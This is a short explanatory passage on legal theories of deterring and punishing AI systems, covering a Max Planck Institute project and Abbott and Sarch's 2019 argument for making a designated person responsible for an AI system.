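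An AI system can be deterred only if it can compare the downsides of its options or obey prohibitions, but neither ability makes it responsible. *AI Crime*, a research project on deterring AI systems at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, compares AI agents to children, who may act intentionally but are not culpable. It would punish only people who fail to build a mechanism for deterrence into their agents or who delegate to them carelessly.

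Punishing an AI system directly comes closest to needing a theory of the system's own responsibility, because a criminal conviction normally condemns the offender. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argued that a coherent case for direct punishment could be built on the law's treatment of companies. They still rejected it, because it would require radical legal changes and they feared that a legal status created to give machines duties would gradually bring them rights. They preferred to make a designated person responsible for an AI system and to punish that person for neglecting the duty.
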